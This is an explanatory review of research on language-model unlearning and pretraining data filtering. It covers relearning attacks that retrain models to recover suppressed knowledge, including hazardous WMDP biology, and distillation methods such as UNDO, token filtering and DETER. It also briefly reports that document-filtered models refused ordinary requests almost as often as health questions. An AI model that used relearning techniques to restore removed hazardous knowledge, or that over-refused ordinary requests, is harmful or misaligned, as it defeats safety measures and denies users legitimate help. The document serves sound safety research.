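Both methods made the biology answers harder to draw out, and RMU did so without affecting the chemistry answers. But even with RMU, the added prompt was shorter than the answer for at least half of the biology questions. A high ratio of answer length to prompt length is good evidence that the model supplies the answer itself, but a low ratio doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

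### Subject matter or sentence form

Testers have to choose the retraining text, and a poor choice could make a hidden fact look absent. Text about a subject close to the target is an obvious choice. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of closeness in BLUR, a benchmark that retrains unlearned models on texts of three degrees of closeness to the target. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, for example, the closest text described Harry himself, the next was about wizards and magic, and the last was Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin page filler. None of the texts contained the answers to the test questions.

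The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the original model's answer reappeared, in the same order, in the retrained model's answer. The table gives the results for gradient ascent.

| Unlearned material | Before retraining | After close text | After less close text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
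| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on how close the retraining text is to the target. They also write that retraining raised the score for every dataset and method, even with unrelated text. On the famous people dataset, however, retraining on filler text lowered the score for all three methods they tested. With NPO, retraining on text about car brands restored slightly more knowledge of famous people (0.26) than retraining on text about films and celebrities (0.25).

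The small rise on hazardous knowledge after retraining on filler may not be recovery either. Gradient ascent had damaged that model so badly that the perplexity of its answers to the forgotten questions was 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model. If retraining made its writing slightly more coherent, its answers would share more words with the originals even if no knowledge had returned.

Yoon and colleagues found two problems with the comparison. BLUR trained the model for one full pass over each of the three texts, so longer texts got more training steps. BLUR also recorded the score only at the end of each pass, although scores rose and fell during it. When they repeated the experiments with an equal number of steps for each text and recorded the best score at any step, most of the advantage of close text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum restored about as much as the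 other two texts.

They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. To measure similarity of form, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

Changing one of the four letters in "cold" gives "cord", so the two words score 0.75. The BLUR texts all score between 0.18 and 0.23 against the target questions. For Harry Potter, Lorem Ipsum scores about the same as the other two texts, which is consistent with its similar effect. For hazardous knowledge and famous people, the text closest in subject is also the closest in form, so these results can't show whether subject or form explains the effect.

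TOFU allows a better comparison. Yoon and colleagues made a Llama-2-7B model unlearn ten authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One target question asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a particular date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They retrained the model on one of two sets:

- **Same subject.** These questions are about the same ten authors but don't ask for their names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The average similarity of form to the target questions is 0.23.
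- **Same form.** These questions ask for the full names of other authors, such as one born in Taipei. The average similarity is 0.45.

The same-form questions restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored names within a few steps, while the same-subject questions restored nothing, however long retraining lasted. This is striking because only the same-subject text contains the missing name, next to the author's birthplace. The objection about accidental cues also mostly doesn't apply here, because a model might guess the right letter on a multiple-choice test but is very unlikely to guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti".

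Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). As unlearning went on, the template became much less probable than the name. Retraining on other authors' names then restored the template, and the forgotten name came back with it.

TOFU's answers are unusually repetitive, so this result doesn't show that form matters as much when the forget set consists of research papers. Subject and form can also both contribute. It is therefore useful to test retraining both on texts that share the target's subject and on texts that share its form, because suppressed knowledge may come back with one kind and not the other.

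The same analysis led to a less damaging way of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in the forget set so they no longer shared a template. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased questions, same-form retraining brought back none of the names. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to keep, with average scores of 0.31 on the retained authors and 0.49 on real authors, compared with 0.16 and 0.40 after unlearning with the original questions. Its score on general facts hardly changed. Part of the damage from the original questions was therefore excess loss, caused by training against sentence patterns that also appear in questions about the retained authors.

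The researchers attribute the smaller loss to faster forgetting, which let them use fewer unlearning steps. If these scores come from a model whose unlearning stopped early, they don't show how much ability remained in the model that withstood retraining after 50 steps.

### Hiding an answer without erasing it

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for the reason that answers return so easily. They estimated how much each unit (a single number inside the model) contributes to the probability of the target answer:

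contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the unit's value, P is the probability of the answer, and ∂P/∂h is how quickly P rises as h rises. A positive contribution supports the answer and a negative one opposes it. If unlearning erases a fact, the supporting contributions should shrink, but if it hides the fact, they can stay the same while opposing contributions grow.

After Llama-3.2-3B unlearned facts about celebrities, contributions opposing the correct answer had generally grown by more than contributions supporting it had shrunk. Yang and colleagues call the units responsible for this growth "spurious unlearning neurons". Further training can easily disturb these units, and the supporting units then produce the answer again.

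The intermediate layers of a model unlearned with GradDiff gave another sign that the knowledge was hidden. In layers 18 to 27, the right answer scored higher than a wrong one only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model still distinguished the two.

The paper's own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to GradDiff whenever opposing contributions change during unlearning. The model then has to forget mainly by weakening the units that support the answer. The table shows results on TOFU for Llama-3.2-3B, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answers. Before unlearning, the model scored 90.4 on the authors it was meant to forget and 93.5 on the others. The retraining used a tenth of the forget set, and the test used the rest. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer to another.

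| Method | Forgotten authors, after unlearning | After retraining | Recovery | Retained authors, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 97% | 93.7 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 87.4 | 96% | 92.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.5 | 48.7 | 41% | 87.5 |
| GradDiff | 19.3 | 45.4 | 37% | 89.4 |
| SSIUU | 17.8 | 31.8 | 19% | 92.7 |

Without the retraining test, RMU would clearly look best, because it has the lowest score on the forgotten authors and lost nothing on the others. But retraining shows that it hid almost all of the knowledge instead of removing it. Gradient ascent and GradDiff left less to recover, but they lowered the model's score on the retained authors by four to six points. SSIUU had the lowest recovery and lost less than one point on the retained authors, which is evidence that real forgetting doesn't require a larger loss of other knowledge.

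That is encouraging, but the test is small. The forget set is 1% of TOFU, or about 40 questions, so the retraining used about four. The retraining may also teach a model how TOFU's answers usually sound. Correct answers paired at random with the wrong questions score about 20, and a model that never learned the facts might well reach 30 after seeing four questions with their real answers. In that case, there was little or nothing left to recover after SSIUU. TOFU facts are also the last thing the model learned before unlearning, and knowledge from its original training may be harder to remove.

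The results on celebrities are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues kept only the forgotten questions that the unlearned model answered wrongly. The score before retraining was therefore 0%, although guessing would normally give 33% because each question had three options. If retraining merely makes the model guess again, the score should move towards 33% without any knowledge returning. Training Llama on 1,000 ordinary instructions raised the score to between 13% and 33%, depending on the method, so those results don't show recovery. Llama reached 68% after gradient ascent and retraining on a tenth of the forget set, which is much better evidence that knowledge returned.

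Retraining and probing sometimes give the same result. In a testbed from May 2026, a suppressed secret returned after a single training step, and a probe could still read it perfectly.

Hiding knowledge can also do damage that a standard benchmark doesn't detect. As part of BLUR, Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term that was common in the hazardous texts. In a model unlearned with RMU, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a loss of nearly a third of its margin above random guessing. Accuracy changed by less than two points with the other methods in the comparison. RMU seems to have made certain words disrupt the model's answers, even in questions about algebra.

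### Models that resist because they have collapsed

A model may also fail to recover the suppressed knowledge because it can no longer answer questions at all. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained each of 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, then repeated the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. Several of the models failed for this reason.

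It also measured how much unlearning had changed each model internally. For a given set of texts, it calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error was to a small change in each parameter, and compared these sensitivities before and after unlearning. A large change in the sensitivities for Wikipedia text, which is unrelated to the target, is a sign of general damage.

| State after unlearning | Methods | Change on Wikipedia text | Accuracy regained on the target (points) |
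|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Ranking these models by how little they regained would put the top and bottom rows first. The models in the top row had not forgotten anything, so they had nothing to regain, while those in the bottom row had also lost their ability on permitted subjects. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by 55% and on neighbouring MMLU subjects, such as virology and college biology, by 57%.

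After RMU, retraining restored 27.4 points of the hazardous-knowledge score, which is close to a full recovery. Gradient ascent brought the score down to chance, so if chance was 25%, the original model scored about 56%. RMU's 48% reduction would then be about 27 points.

Unlike the attacks that avoid the target material, this one retrained the models on some of the forgotten documents, so it might have taught them the answers again. The barely changed models help to rule that out. They gained at most 0.6 points from the same retraining, despite having plenty of room to improve, so the 50 documents taught them very little that the questions test. The control is imperfect because a model that has forgotten how to handle such questions could gain from practice that an intact model doesn't need.

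*TRIAGE* reports that models with larger internal changes on the forget set tended to regain more (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the three models that barely changed had nothing to regain. The correlation also can't show whether a collapsed model has permanently lost the target knowledge. All the models received the same fairly mild retraining, and a badly damaged one may need more before any remaining knowledge appears in its answers.

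The same method can also end up in different rows on different models. For example, RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B. If RMU appeared to withstand retraining on that model, the reason might be that it had done almost nothing.

### Comparing three models with similar target scores

Suppose an original model scores 64% on a four-option target test and 60% on a general benchmark. Three other models score close to chance on the target test. One has suppressed the knowledge, one never learned it, and one has collapsed. All three then go through the same retraining. The scores in the table are invented.

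| Invented scores | Target, before → after retraining | Recovery by the formula | General benchmark, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 28% → 58% | 30/36 = 83% | 58% → 58% |
| Never-learned | 28% → 34% | 6/36 = 17% | 59% → 59% |
| Collapsed | 26% → 28% | 2/38 = 5% | 27% → 29% |

The never-learned model had nothing to recover, so its six points came from what the retraining taught it. If the retraining taught the suppressed model the same amount, 24 of its 30 points came from knowledge it already had, and its true recovery was 24/36, or 67%.

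The suppressed model and the model that never learned the knowledge need the same number of training steps and the same choice of settings. Yoon and colleagues report the best score from any step, and Yang and colleagues report the best from several learning rates. Reporting the best score avoids missing a brief recovery, but the best of many noisy scores is higher than a typical one, so the never-learned model's best score has to come from just as many attempts.

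Training a version of a large model that never learned the suppressed knowledge can take a great deal of compute. With TOFU it takes little, because experimenters can train a fresh copy of the starting model on only the authors it is meant to know.

The collapsed model has the lowest recovery, even lower than the model that never had the knowledge, because the collapse also damaged its general ability, leaving its general score at 27%. To check whether it still has the target knowledge, testers could train it on unrelated text until its general score is back near 58%, then retrain it like the others. If the target score then jumps to 55%, the damage was hiding the knowledge. If it rises only to about 34%, the knowledge is probably gone, although removing it didn't require collapsing the model.

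The suppressed model lost 2/35, or 6%, of its original general score above chance, which is the loss from hiding the target. The never-learned model's general score is 1/35, or 3%, lower than the original's, which estimates the loss from not having the knowledge at all. In this example, hiding the knowledge reduces the score more than never learning it, so a developer can't assume that the loss from suppression is a lower limit on the loss from removal.

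## Removing multiplication while keeping addition

Using retraining to tell hidden knowledge from absent knowledge works best when the tester compares two models that gave the same answers beforehand. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such a pair in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They chose multiplication and division as the abilities to remove, and addition and subtraction as the abilities to keep. Their language model had 300 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch several times.

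They generated a million problems, some written as equations and others as short stories about marbles or cookies. The numbers ran from 1 to 50 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 20 for multiplication and division. They trained the original model on all four operations mixed with ordinary English text, and the never-learned model on only addition, subtraction and English. Arithmetic made up a quarter of the first mixture and an eighth of the second, so if the four operations were equally common, both models trained on the same amount of addition and subtraction.

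### Two models with the same outputs

In distillation, researchers train one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Lee and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They gave the never-learned model English text and problems with all four operations, and took its probabilities for each next token as the standard to match.
2. They trained a copy of the original model to give the same probabilities.
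3. They trained a second student in the same way, but starting from random parameters.
4. They retrained both students and the never-learned model on multiplication and division.

In steps 2 and 3, the training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student:

Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

P is the teacher's probability for a token, Q is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero only if the two models agree exactly. To match the teacher on "6 × 7 =", for example, the student must reproduce the never-learned model's wrong guesses in the same proportions.

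The divergence fell almost to zero for both students. But the copy of the original then relearned multiplication and division quickly, while the student with the random start relearned them about as slowly as the never-learned model. This happened at all ten learning rates tested.

The retraining used about 2 million tokens, or about 2% of the original training, and the researchers reported the best score from any learning rate. In the comments on the forum version, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of them notes that even the model that had never learned multiplication, and so had nothing to recover, reached 50% on it.

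Both students had the same teacher, training text and number of steps, and differed only in their starting parameters. The copy therefore relearned faster because of something the matching left in the original's parameters. This was probably multiplication, but the copy had also received twice as much training in English and addition as the other student, and a better-trained model may learn any new arithmetic faster. A third student could distinguish between these explanations if it started from a model with extra training in English and addition but none in multiplication.

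The suppression and loss formulas use only scores, so they can't distinguish the copy from the never-learned model. *RULER* (2026) reports a similar gap between what models output and what they contain, in models trained on tables of records. One of the five unlearning methods it tested trains a copy of the original to match a randomly initialised model on the records to be forgotten. None of the five methods constrained what the intermediate layers represented.

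### What the suppression cost

A developer with a model that never learned the target material could release that model, so a practical method needs a different teacher. Lee and colleagues made one by unlearning. They mostly used MaxEnt, which trains a model to assign equal probability to every token on the target material while training it as usual on the permitted material. The table also includes the unlearning methods GradDiff and RMU. Chance is zero in the table because the problems are not multiple choice.

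| Method and setting | Addition and subtraction | Loss | Multiplication and division | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5% | – | 86.8% | – |
| MaxEnt, weakest setting | 86.0% | 2% | 12.8% | 85% |
| MaxEnt, one step stronger | 83.0% | 5% | 5.3% | 94% |
| MaxEnt, setting used as teacher | 79.5% | 9% | 1.3% | 99% |
| GradDiff, best setting | 81.5% | 7% | 1.5% | 98% |
| RMU, setting used as teacher | 61.5% | 30% | 6.8% | 92% |

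With MaxEnt, most of the loss came with the last few points of suppression. The scores are all multiples of a quarter of a per cent, so the test probably had 400 questions and a standard error of about two points, and neighbouring rows may differ by chance. The fall from 86.0% to 79.5% is probably real and fits the argument from linked facts. But RMU lost 30% while MaxEnt lost 5% at slightly stronger suppression, so at least five-sixths of RMU's loss was unnecessary for the suppression it achieved.

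These losses may be underestimates. At its weakest setting, GradDiff hardly affected multiplication but raised the addition score to about 91%, because the method also trains the model on the permitted material. Measured from 91%, GradDiff's loss at its best setting is about 11% instead of 7%.

### Unlearning, then starting again

Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned teacher into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned the target much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the never-learned model. The student of the RMU teacher did less well in arithmetic, which the researchers attribute to the teacher's poor balance of retained and suppressed ability.

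In a later personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee explains that a fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it never builds the structure behind abilities the teacher doesn't show. He connects this with separate research in which a teacher passed hidden traits to a student through unrelated data, but only if both started from the same parameters.

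Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training the original did. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it and then uses distillation to repair the damage. Each parameter θ becomes

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a random value of the kind used to start a new model, α sets how much of the old parameter to give up, and β sets the size of the noise. Suppose θ is 0.50, N is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. Then θ′ is 0.20 + 0.012 = 0.212. At this setting, used in much of the paper, the "noise" step mostly shrinks the parameters, and shrinking alone (β = 0) can also be effective.

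Distillation continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's score on the permitted material, or until it has seen the whole training set once. The MaxEnt teacher scored 79.5% on addition and subtraction, so its student can stop at 75.5%. That is 14% below the original model's 87.5%, with most of the loss coming from the unlearning and the rest from the stopping rule. The rule also covers only addition and subtraction. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's headline score while losing other abilities, so the distilled models should also be tested on English and on word problems that need no arithmetic.

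### What resistance costs in computing

Lee and colleagues measured resistance to relearning on a scale from the unlearned model to the never-learned one:

resistance = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_never − P_unlearned)

Here P is a model's target score after the retraining attack. If the unlearned model scores 90%, the never-learned model 50% and the UNDO model 70% (the 90% and 70% are invented), resistance is 20/40, or 50%. Relative compute is the number of distillation steps divided by the number of steps needed to train a model from scratch on filtered data.

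A larger α gave more resistance but needed more distillation. In a parallel experiment that removed Korean while keeping English, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the amount of distillation, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, resistance rose more steeply at first as distillation increased, but the improvement only became meaningful from an α of about 0.55. An α of 0.6 required distillation on about 20% of the original training data in arithmetic and 35% in the language experiment.

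| Approach | Training steps, relative to retraining | Resistance | Data that needs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone | very few | 0% by definition | about 0.01% |
| UNDO, medium setting | about 30% | about 50% | about 0.01% |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% | about 100% | about 0.01% |
| Retraining on filtered data | 100% | 100% by definition | all of it |

The paper describes the 60–80% as a share of compute, but it is a share of training steps. In each distillation step, the teacher also has to process the text, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the computation when teacher and student are the same size. So 60–80% of the steps amounts to roughly 80–107% of the computation. At the strongest setting, developers would therefore save mainly on labelling.

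A commenter in the forum discussion also disputes that saving, arguing that developers could label a small sample, train a classifier on it and use it to filter the rest. He calls 30% of full training for half the resistance "brutally expensive"; he had hoped for near-complete removal at 1%. The researchers reply that partial resistance was not previously available for part of the compute. They add that companies already distil many models to make them cheaper to run, so for those models only the unlearning step is an extra expense. The commenter accepts that a partial run using little compute could be useful for checking a target before a full distillation.

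The loss in capability also depends on how much training the model originally had. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion in the model's original training. The next table shows how much of its MMLU score the model regained at each α, with the loss corrected for guessing.

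| α | MMLU after distillation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% | – |
| 0.25 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 100% |

The α that worked well in arithmetic reduced this model to chance-level performance. The researchers used 0.25, which made relearning harder, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and MMLU score. They attribute this to the short distillation. If they are right, more computing could remove the excess loss, but a fifth of the original training data would be 400 billion tokens, over 1,300 times what they used. A developer without that much computing has to accept either some lost ability or a model that relearns more easily.

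In his essay, Lee doubts that any method can robustly remove an ability with little compute. He argues that networks don't store abilities separately, so removing one means rebuilding structure that supports many others. He thinks removal requires enough damage to the model, but that such damage doesn't guarantee removal. Two later papers suggest that the damage could be better aimed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the size of a change to the parameters can't by itself distinguish selective unlearning from random damage, and that resistance to relearning also depends on changing the parameters that matter for the target while sparing those that matter for the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two unlearning methods with nearly equal target scores and similar general prediction error, and found that the version with an added component regained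 less of the target after retraining. Neither result shows that a method using little compute can match a model that never learned the target, but both make it premature to treat the compute UNDO uses as the minimum.

### When one ability implies another

Addition and multiplication use the same numerals and the same kinds of word problem, so a model can presumably use much of the same representation of numbers for both. But the never-learned model acquired addition without multiplication, so training can evidently leave out a target ability that shares representations with a permitted one.

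Distillation may fail to separate abilities that are more entangled. In a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, Lee and colleagues made a teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, but its student still relearned the ability easily. They say this would not have happened if they had filtered the data. A student can learn things from a teacher's probabilities that the training text doesn't contain. One of the researchers gives the example of a company with one secret data centre and one public one. Even if the text mentions only the public location, a teacher that knows both will give both a high probability, and the student will learn the secret one. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found this kind of transfer in experiments where students acquired a teacher's knowledge of a domain they had never seen.

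Multiplication also follows from addition, since 6 × 7 is 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7. A model that can add has the premises for every product, much as a model that has learned who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are has the premises for the deleted family fact. The never-learned model didn't derive multiplication, but it had little chance to. It was small and had practised short sums with answers no higher than 100, while 174 of the 400 products of two numbers from 1 to 20 are higher than that. The original model had only 400 products to learn and hundreds of thousands of practice problems, so it may have memorised the products. Lee and colleagues may therefore have removed a times table, which is closer to a list of facts than to a method of calculation.

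A larger model that writes out its reasoning could work out 6 × 7 by adding six sevens, without any retraining. Removing the times table would only slow it down. To stop it from multiplying, a developer would have to damage addition or block the step from repeated addition to a product. The arithmetic experiment doesn't estimate what the model would lose in either case.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that capable models might work out lost knowledge again, but argue that this is harder without experience of the subject and that some details, such as the security arrangements at a particular data centre, are difficult to deduce. Lee adds that developers can more easily catch a model that has to reason its way to dangerous knowledge, as long as it reasons in readable text. These arguments are plausible for a laboratory protocol with many specific steps. They are much weaker for inferring a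 writer's age, because every message contains new clues and the model needs only a general knowledge of language to use them.

Experimenters could test when removing multiplication stops being enough to suppress it. They would train models of increasing size on addition but not multiplication, then test them on multiplication before any retraining, with no limit on the intermediate sums each can write out. If accuracy rises with size, even perfect removal will suppress multiplication less and less as models improve.

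## Leaving medicine out of the training data

The model with no multiplication in its training data was small enough to train from scratch on chosen problems. To leave out a whole subject such as medicine, developers have to filter the pretraining data, the collection of text from which a language model first learns. Filtering doesn't damage a finished model as unlearning can, but it may remove text that would also have helped the model learn permitted subjects.

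Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this loss by filtering medicine out of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to retain biology, a neighbouring subject. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models also trained on more text, so the largest took nearly 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

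The definition of medicine used to filter the training data covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy, which stayed in. Biologists would consider some of the removed material biology, so this definition makes some loss in biology unavoidable.

### Filtering words instead of pages

Most filters keep or discard whole documents. One page in FineWeb-Edu discusses growing edible vaccines in sweet potatoes, so a document filter must either discard the plant science or keep the immunology. Such pages are common. Rathi and Radford found that about 77% of documents contain some medical tokens, but only 37% are more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, and only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

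They therefore filtered individual tokens, which they labelled as follows:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and had language models describe its components and pick out the medical ones. About 600 remained.
2. They marked a token as medical if it activated at least two of these components very strongly.
3. They also marked any token next to a marked one if it activated at least one of the components at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step is meant to catch all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".
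4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens, labelled in this way, and ran it over the whole collection. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to influenza or to computer security.

The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. Pretraining either keeps the marked tokens in the input without training the model to predict them (loss masking) or replaces them with a placeholder (removal).

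Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter by training 521-million-parameter models and varying how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When the two filters made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained with the token filter were better at predicting biology text. The document filter's additional damage to biology prediction was therefore excess loss.

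### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The paper's best-known result is a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model. To calculate it, the researchers measured how badly the filtered model predicts medical text and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally badly:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

The slowdown is C_filtered / C_unfiltered, where C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_unfiltered is the compute used to train an unfiltered model that performs equally badly. (The paper's appendix inverts the fraction, which would give 1/7,000.) Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30.

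The filtered model is therefore about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. That ordinary model would have about 22 million parameters, if compute grows with the square of model size. The smallest model in the researchers' main series has 61 million, so the 1/7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the sizes they tested. The figure also doesn't directly measure how much work an attacker would need to do to restore the missing knowledge.

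The slowdown grew with model size, which the paper describes as filtering becoming more effective. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. The slowdown can grow even if the gap in prediction error between filtered and unfiltered models stays the same. Suppose that an unfiltered model's error is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, and that filtering always adds 1.0 to the error (both numbers are invented). When the unfiltered error is 3.0, the slowdown is (4.0/3.0)²⁰, or about 315. When it falls to 2.5, the slowdown is (3.5/2.5)²⁰, or about 837. Reducing error by a given amount takes more compute at larger scale, so the same gap corresponds to a larger slowdown.

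### Medicine, biology and everything else

Predicting medical text is also a biased test of loss masking, because loss masking removes the training to predict that text. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the 1.8-billion-parameter models two medical exams, one from India and one from the United States. The filtered models scored around chance. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects. But the researchers had found smaller models too weak for these exams to be informative, and even the largest may have learned little advanced biology without filtering.

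When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Correctness scores from a judge model fell by a factor of 10 to 20 on common health questions, while answers to ordinary instructions got only slightly worse. Both results come from a single training run.

A model with no medical knowledge may still need to recognise a medical question, for example to decline it. The researchers trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

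Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learns to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to recognise medicine as a whole. But it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse to discuss one but not the other.

### Training against medicine as well

The researchers also retrained the models on PubMed, a database of medical papers, until they predicted held-out papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as a model suppressed with RMU, the activation-scrambling method. Loss masking needed three times as much as RMU, and document filtering 1.5 times. RMU initially made the model much worse than filtering did, but most of that effect vanished within a few steps of retraining. With every method,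 larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining compute, and this share fell fastest for RMU.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make medicine harder to learn by training against it during pretraining. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. These extra steps add only about 2% to the compute.

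Stronger gradient ascent makes retraining harder but also does more damage elsewhere, so comparing the methods only on resistance to retraining would rank the most destructive one highest. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose settings that gave the methods roughly the same "general loss", meaning prediction error on permitted text, and then compared how much retraining each withstood.

The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The first three numeric columns show the rise in prediction error relative to an unfiltered model. For biology and medicine, this is the error in predicting the correct answers to exam questions.

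| Method | General text | Biology answers | Medical answers | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent (DETER) | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

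DETER needed about 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone. The methods' errors on general text don't match exactly, but DETER's is lower than RMU's and token filtering's, so its advantage over them didn't come from doing more general damage. Filtering alone did less damage than DETER to both general text and biology.

The general figure in the first column does not always reflect losses in a particular subject. Document filtering slightly improved that figure but raised the error on biology by 0.44. If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, each token of a correct biology answer became about a third less likely on average (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64).

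An experiment with a smaller model shows this more clearly. Training software uses running averages of past updates to compute the next one. When ordinary training and gradient ascent shared these averages, the general error fell by 0.01, compared with 0.02 when each had its own. But the error on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, and retraining was no harder.

### Sparing biology or lasting longer

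Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent only to the medical tokens within each document. They report that this spared biology better than applying it to whole documents, but was easier to undo. In models with 113 million parameters, they divided the rise in error on biology text by the rise on medical text, so a lower ratio means more selective suppression. One token-level version had a ratio of 1.04 and took 2.43 times as much retraining to undo as filtering alone. The whole-document version had a ratio of 1.11 and took 3.05 times as much retraining as filtering alone.

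The effect is small, and another token-level version had a ratio of 1.12, no better than removing whole documents. With a different training algorithm, both token-level versions were slightly more selective and slightly easier to undo. The researchers trained each model only once and suggest that errors in the token labels may explain why the token-level versions were easier to undo. All these ratios are above 1, so in models of this size, performance on biology text fell at least as much as performance on medical text.

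The timing of suppression gives better evidence of a trade-off. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting gradient ascent at the beginning of pretraining raised the error on biology answers by 0.70 and made retraining take 13.5 times as long as with filtering alone. Starting it 60% of the way through increased these figures to 1.02 and 16.0. Both smaller models showed the same pattern, possibly because starting later disrupts more of what biology and medicine share, which leaves more to rebuild during retraining.

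That trade-off applies between settings of a single method. In the billion-parameter comparison, DETER reduced biology performance less than RMU or token filtering did, and its effect lasted longer, so a better method can improve both.

In absolute terms, none of these models resisted retraining for long. DETER's 2.09 million tokens are about 51 training steps, and filtering alone held out for only two or three. But a model can learn to predict PubMed papers well before it regains medical knowledge. When the 521-million-parameter filtered model first matched the unfiltered one on PubMed, its error on medical answers was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before retraining. The DETER model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, which still left it far behind. Retraining probably taught both models how medical papers are written before it taught them much medicine. Rathi and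 Radford used the same kind of PubMed test, so their figures may also understate how long the knowledge takes to return.

### Working out what the data leaves out

A filter can remove every statement of a fact from the training data and still leave evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer an unstated fact from such evidence when no single document is enough on its own.

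The researchers gave five cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each. Each example stated the coded city's distance or direction from a known city. "City 50337", for example, was Paris. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and several together identify it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't simply name a close neighbour, and they added noise to the distances.

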